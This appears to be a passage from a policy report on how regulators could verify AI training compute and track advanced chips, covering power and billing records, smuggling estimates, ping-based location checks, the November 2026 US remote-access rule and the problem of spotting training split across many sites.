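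Classifying jobs from the outside is less intrusive. Ansari reports that programs using measurements such as power use, network bandwidth and memory traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Those results come from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested the programs against someone who disguises a training run as other work.

Even if no one disguises their jobs, 95 percent accuracy may not be enough. If a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, 100 of which train AI models, a program that misclassifies 5 percent of each kind will correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. More than four in five of its alarms would be false. A regulator could still use the program to choose which jobs to re-run, but couldn't accuse anyone on its results alone.

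Another approach is to make secret training impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering a user's question requires sending out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart therefore find it promising to group chips, say 128 at a time, with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The group could serve an existing model but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would have to monitor the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

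### What other evidence can add

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could eventually verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat all six. They count satellite images only as a supplement, because satellites are easier to fool.

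| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips of each type a buyer received | Where the chips went after a resale, or what they did |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and waste heat in infrared | How many chips are inside, or what they are doing |
| Power draw | Roughly how much equipment is busy, and for how long | Whether the work is AI training |
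| Network traffic | Whether chips are working together, and possibly whether they ran the declared job | Anything about chips without a tap |
| Inspections | Which chips are at a declared site that day | Earlier work, or sites nobody declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation, including hidden sites and false logs | That no violation occurred, if everyone stays silent |

Cloud companies' billing records are the easiest of these sources to use now, because they already include chip-hours, chip types and how a customer's chips were connected. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to total each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at any code. With the example chips at 40 percent utilisation, $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A customer who split the work equally among three clouds would use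 only 2.3 million at each, so the companies or the regulator would have to combine their records to see the total. Developers that own their chips have no cloud billing records to check.

Electricity use is hard to hide, but it is only a rough measure of compute. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. The whole site then uses 150 megawatts, of which the 6,000 unexplained chips use 9. A meter can easily detect 9 megawatts. But if the regulator can predict the power needed for the declared jobs only to within 5 percent, or about 7 megawatts, prediction error could account for most of the gap.

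Smaller runs would not show up in power readings. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts (3,600 kilowatt-hours a day), a thousandth of that site's demand. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from other continuous heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

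Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 50 employees know about a hidden run and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 78 percent. With five employees, it is 14 percent. But colleagues who face the same threats or rewards may all stay silent, so even the 78 percent figure could be far too high in a country that punishes informers.

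Baker and colleagues wrote in their July 2025 proposal that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They expected that determined states could get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress, but that the personnel-based layers could offer some assurance with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments willing to grant physical access to data centres can often do without the missing technology.

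### Estimating a run from public information

Outside analysts already estimate the compute used for models whose developers disclose nothing. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of such estimates, uses the same two formulas as the EU, with inputs from announcements, technical papers and reports of chip purchases. When those inputs are missing, analysts can compare a model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence and gives their margins of error as multiples of the estimate rather than a few percent.

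The uncertainty in a compute estimate is appropriately expressed as a multiple because errors in the inputs compound. Suppose a developer used between 20,000 and 40,000 of the example chips for 60 to 120 days, at a utilisation of 30 to 50 percent. The lowest values give $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the highest give $2.1 \times 10^{26}$. A middle estimate of $8 \times 10^{25}$ could be wrong by a factor of up to about 2.6 in either direction.

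Every value in that range is above the EU threshold, so the estimate would be enough for the AI Office to ask why the developer hadn't notified it. It wouldn't settle whether California's law applied, and it could never show whether a developer's reported figure was within the EU's 30 percent margin of error. Estimates from test scores can also be too high, because a developer with better methods, or one that trained on a stronger model's output, can get high scores from less compute. Analysts also can't estimate the compute of a model that a developer keeps secret, because they have no scores to compare.

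### How many chips are missing from the records

A chip register is useful only to the extent that it is complete, and smuggling is the best-documented way for chips to end up outside it. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow its military and technological progress. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these restrictions. Its task is similar to that of a regulator of training compute because both need to know where chips are and who uses them.

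Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure appears in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a chip-tracking study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explains that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. The chips in those schemes give a minimum count, and the researchers then used statistical models to estimate the total.

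The models depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether that share is half or 90 percent. If investigators had found 50,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

Even the low end of such a range would matter for a compute threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, about 3,200 of the example chips, less than 1 percent of 450,000, could perform $10^{25}$ operations in 90 days. Smugglers have moved more than 3,200 chips in a single deal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. But smuggled chips can end up with many separate buyers, and a buyer with 50 chips can't train a frontier model.

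Sales records become less useful with each resale. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct the route from public documents. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced restricted NVIDIA chips through Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. The report identified purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the owners behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. These records can lead an investigator to a company, but they don't show what the chips computed.

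US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose a smuggling route, but they cover only shipments the authorities already suspect.

Smuggling estimates also leave out chips that China bought legally. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China. Appel (2026) reports in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* that, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, NVIDIA sold, with Commerce Department approval, at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military.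 Even perfect tracking would not have flagged these chips, because they were where they were allowed to be. If both the committee's figure and the smuggling estimates are right, these licensed sales exceeded two years of smuggling.

### Checking where a chip is

The CSET study compared five ways to check a chip's location after export: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judged each on whether the result was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a type of geolocation, met all four criteria.

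In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long it takes to receive a reply signed with the chip's secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds of the challenge is at most 450 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

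The method is weaker if someone extracts the chip's key, because a device in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart therefore regard protecting the key as the main security problem.

Ping-based location verification gives only an approximate location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. It also doesn't identify who is using the chips. If a company in Beijing rented chips in Malaysia over the internet, the pings would show only that the chips were in Malaysia.

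CSET simulated the costs and results of both qualifying methods, physical inspections and ping-based checks, in more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. All the scenarios come from one model, so any mistake in it would affect them all. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious ping.

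On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. NVIDIA says it will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are still where they should be.

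NVIDIA's chip location check is one of the largest uses of chip verification in the field so far, but it doesn't test compute accounting because it establishes where a chip is, not how much it computed. NVIDIA gave no starting date or list of chip models, and it didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that the signed evidence behind the tool works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the older H200. The customer runs the tool, so its reliability depends on the security of the chip. Well-resourced adversaries might be able to fake a chip's location.

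### The dispute over mandatory tracking

The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for advanced chips, was still before Congress at the end of November 2026. Its supporters argue that BIS has too few people to follow chips through several countries and needs help deciding where to look. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that verification would let American companies export more chips, because the government would no longer have to choose between imposing broad bans and tolerating large-scale smuggling.

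Opponents of tracking AI chips doubt that a chip's location means much by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation.

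The objection about control is stronger, since a ping can't identify the user. The objection about feasibility is less convincing for a software check that needs only an approximate location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think tank proposal from 2024, judged checks based on signal delays feasible and relatively cheap. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists measures that governments could introduce in about a year. A chip that stops responding, or responds from the wrong region, would at least give BIS a reason to send an inspector.

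### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department made rented computing power a separate target of its export controls. According to the department's press release (BIS, 2026), the new rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters, or ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

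In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. If the example chips reach their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, each scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 chips would need more than a year to perform $10^{25}$ operations.

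The rule took effect on 19 November, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. BIS also now requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

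BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. This makes a cloud company a second reporting party alongside its customer. Unlike an employer reporting wages, however, the cloud company loses revenue if it discovers a forbidden customer, so its report is less trustworthy than an employer's unless BIS checks it or the penalties are high.

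The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for this purpose without a licence and use some to train a language model. The chips would be in the right country and the customer's name would be correct, so only a check of the workload could reveal the training. BIS may therefore need the classification and re-running methods that researchers designed for treaties.

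### Secrecy, cost and training across many sites

Developers have good reasons to resist these checks. A verifier who can repeat a training run has everything needed to steal the model, and a government could use verification powers to gain control over companies it dislikes. Baker and colleagues would address these risks by limiting oversight to jobs that use thousands of chips for several months and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

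Those who favour verification can reply that some checks expose much less information than others. A ping reveals a rough location, and a power meter reveals little about the model. A regulator could start with these measurements and demand a re-run only if the accounts left too much unexplained. A domestic regulator also has an easier task than a foreign government, because it can send staff to work inside the developer's data centre and prosecute them if they leak secrets. If a developer refused even that, the regulator could treat the refusal as evidence against the developer, as Baker and colleagues say happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

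Costs vary just as widely. NVIDIA's tool is free for customers (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and a cloud company already has billing records. Trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures and sensors would be new expenses, which are easiest to justify for developers near a threshold or between governments that don't trust each other.

Training across several sites is the hardest case to confirm from outside. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart into a single cluster. A regulator can account for two large, declared sites without much difficulty by adding their chips together. Scher and Thiergart are more concerned about secret runs spread over many groups of around 5,000 chips, and conclude that governments may have to monitor even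 fairly small data centres.

Unexplained chip-hours that look harmless at each site can together be enough for a prohibited run. Suppose 20 data centres have 10,000 of the example chips each, and each leaves 2 percent of its chip-hours unexplained over 90 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the unexplained hours at one site could supply about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, far below the EU threshold. Across all 20 sites, the total is $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which exceeds it. A regulator would see that a violation was possible only if it added up the unexplained hours across sites instead of approving each site separately.

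Distance between sites helps regulators somewhat, because the chips have to exchange data over slower links, which lowers their utilisation and creates traffic that a network operator could notice. If utilisation fell to 20 percent, the same unexplained hours would yield only $6.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a regulator can't count on utilisation falling.

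The November rule counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could rent 740 chips from each of five cloud companies, just below the threshold at each. Together, the 3,700 chips could perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 78 days if the distance between sites didn't slow them down. The sites might count as linked while they trained one model, but each company would see only the 740 chips it had rented out. To discover the link, BIS would have to compare all five companies' records or find the traffic between them.
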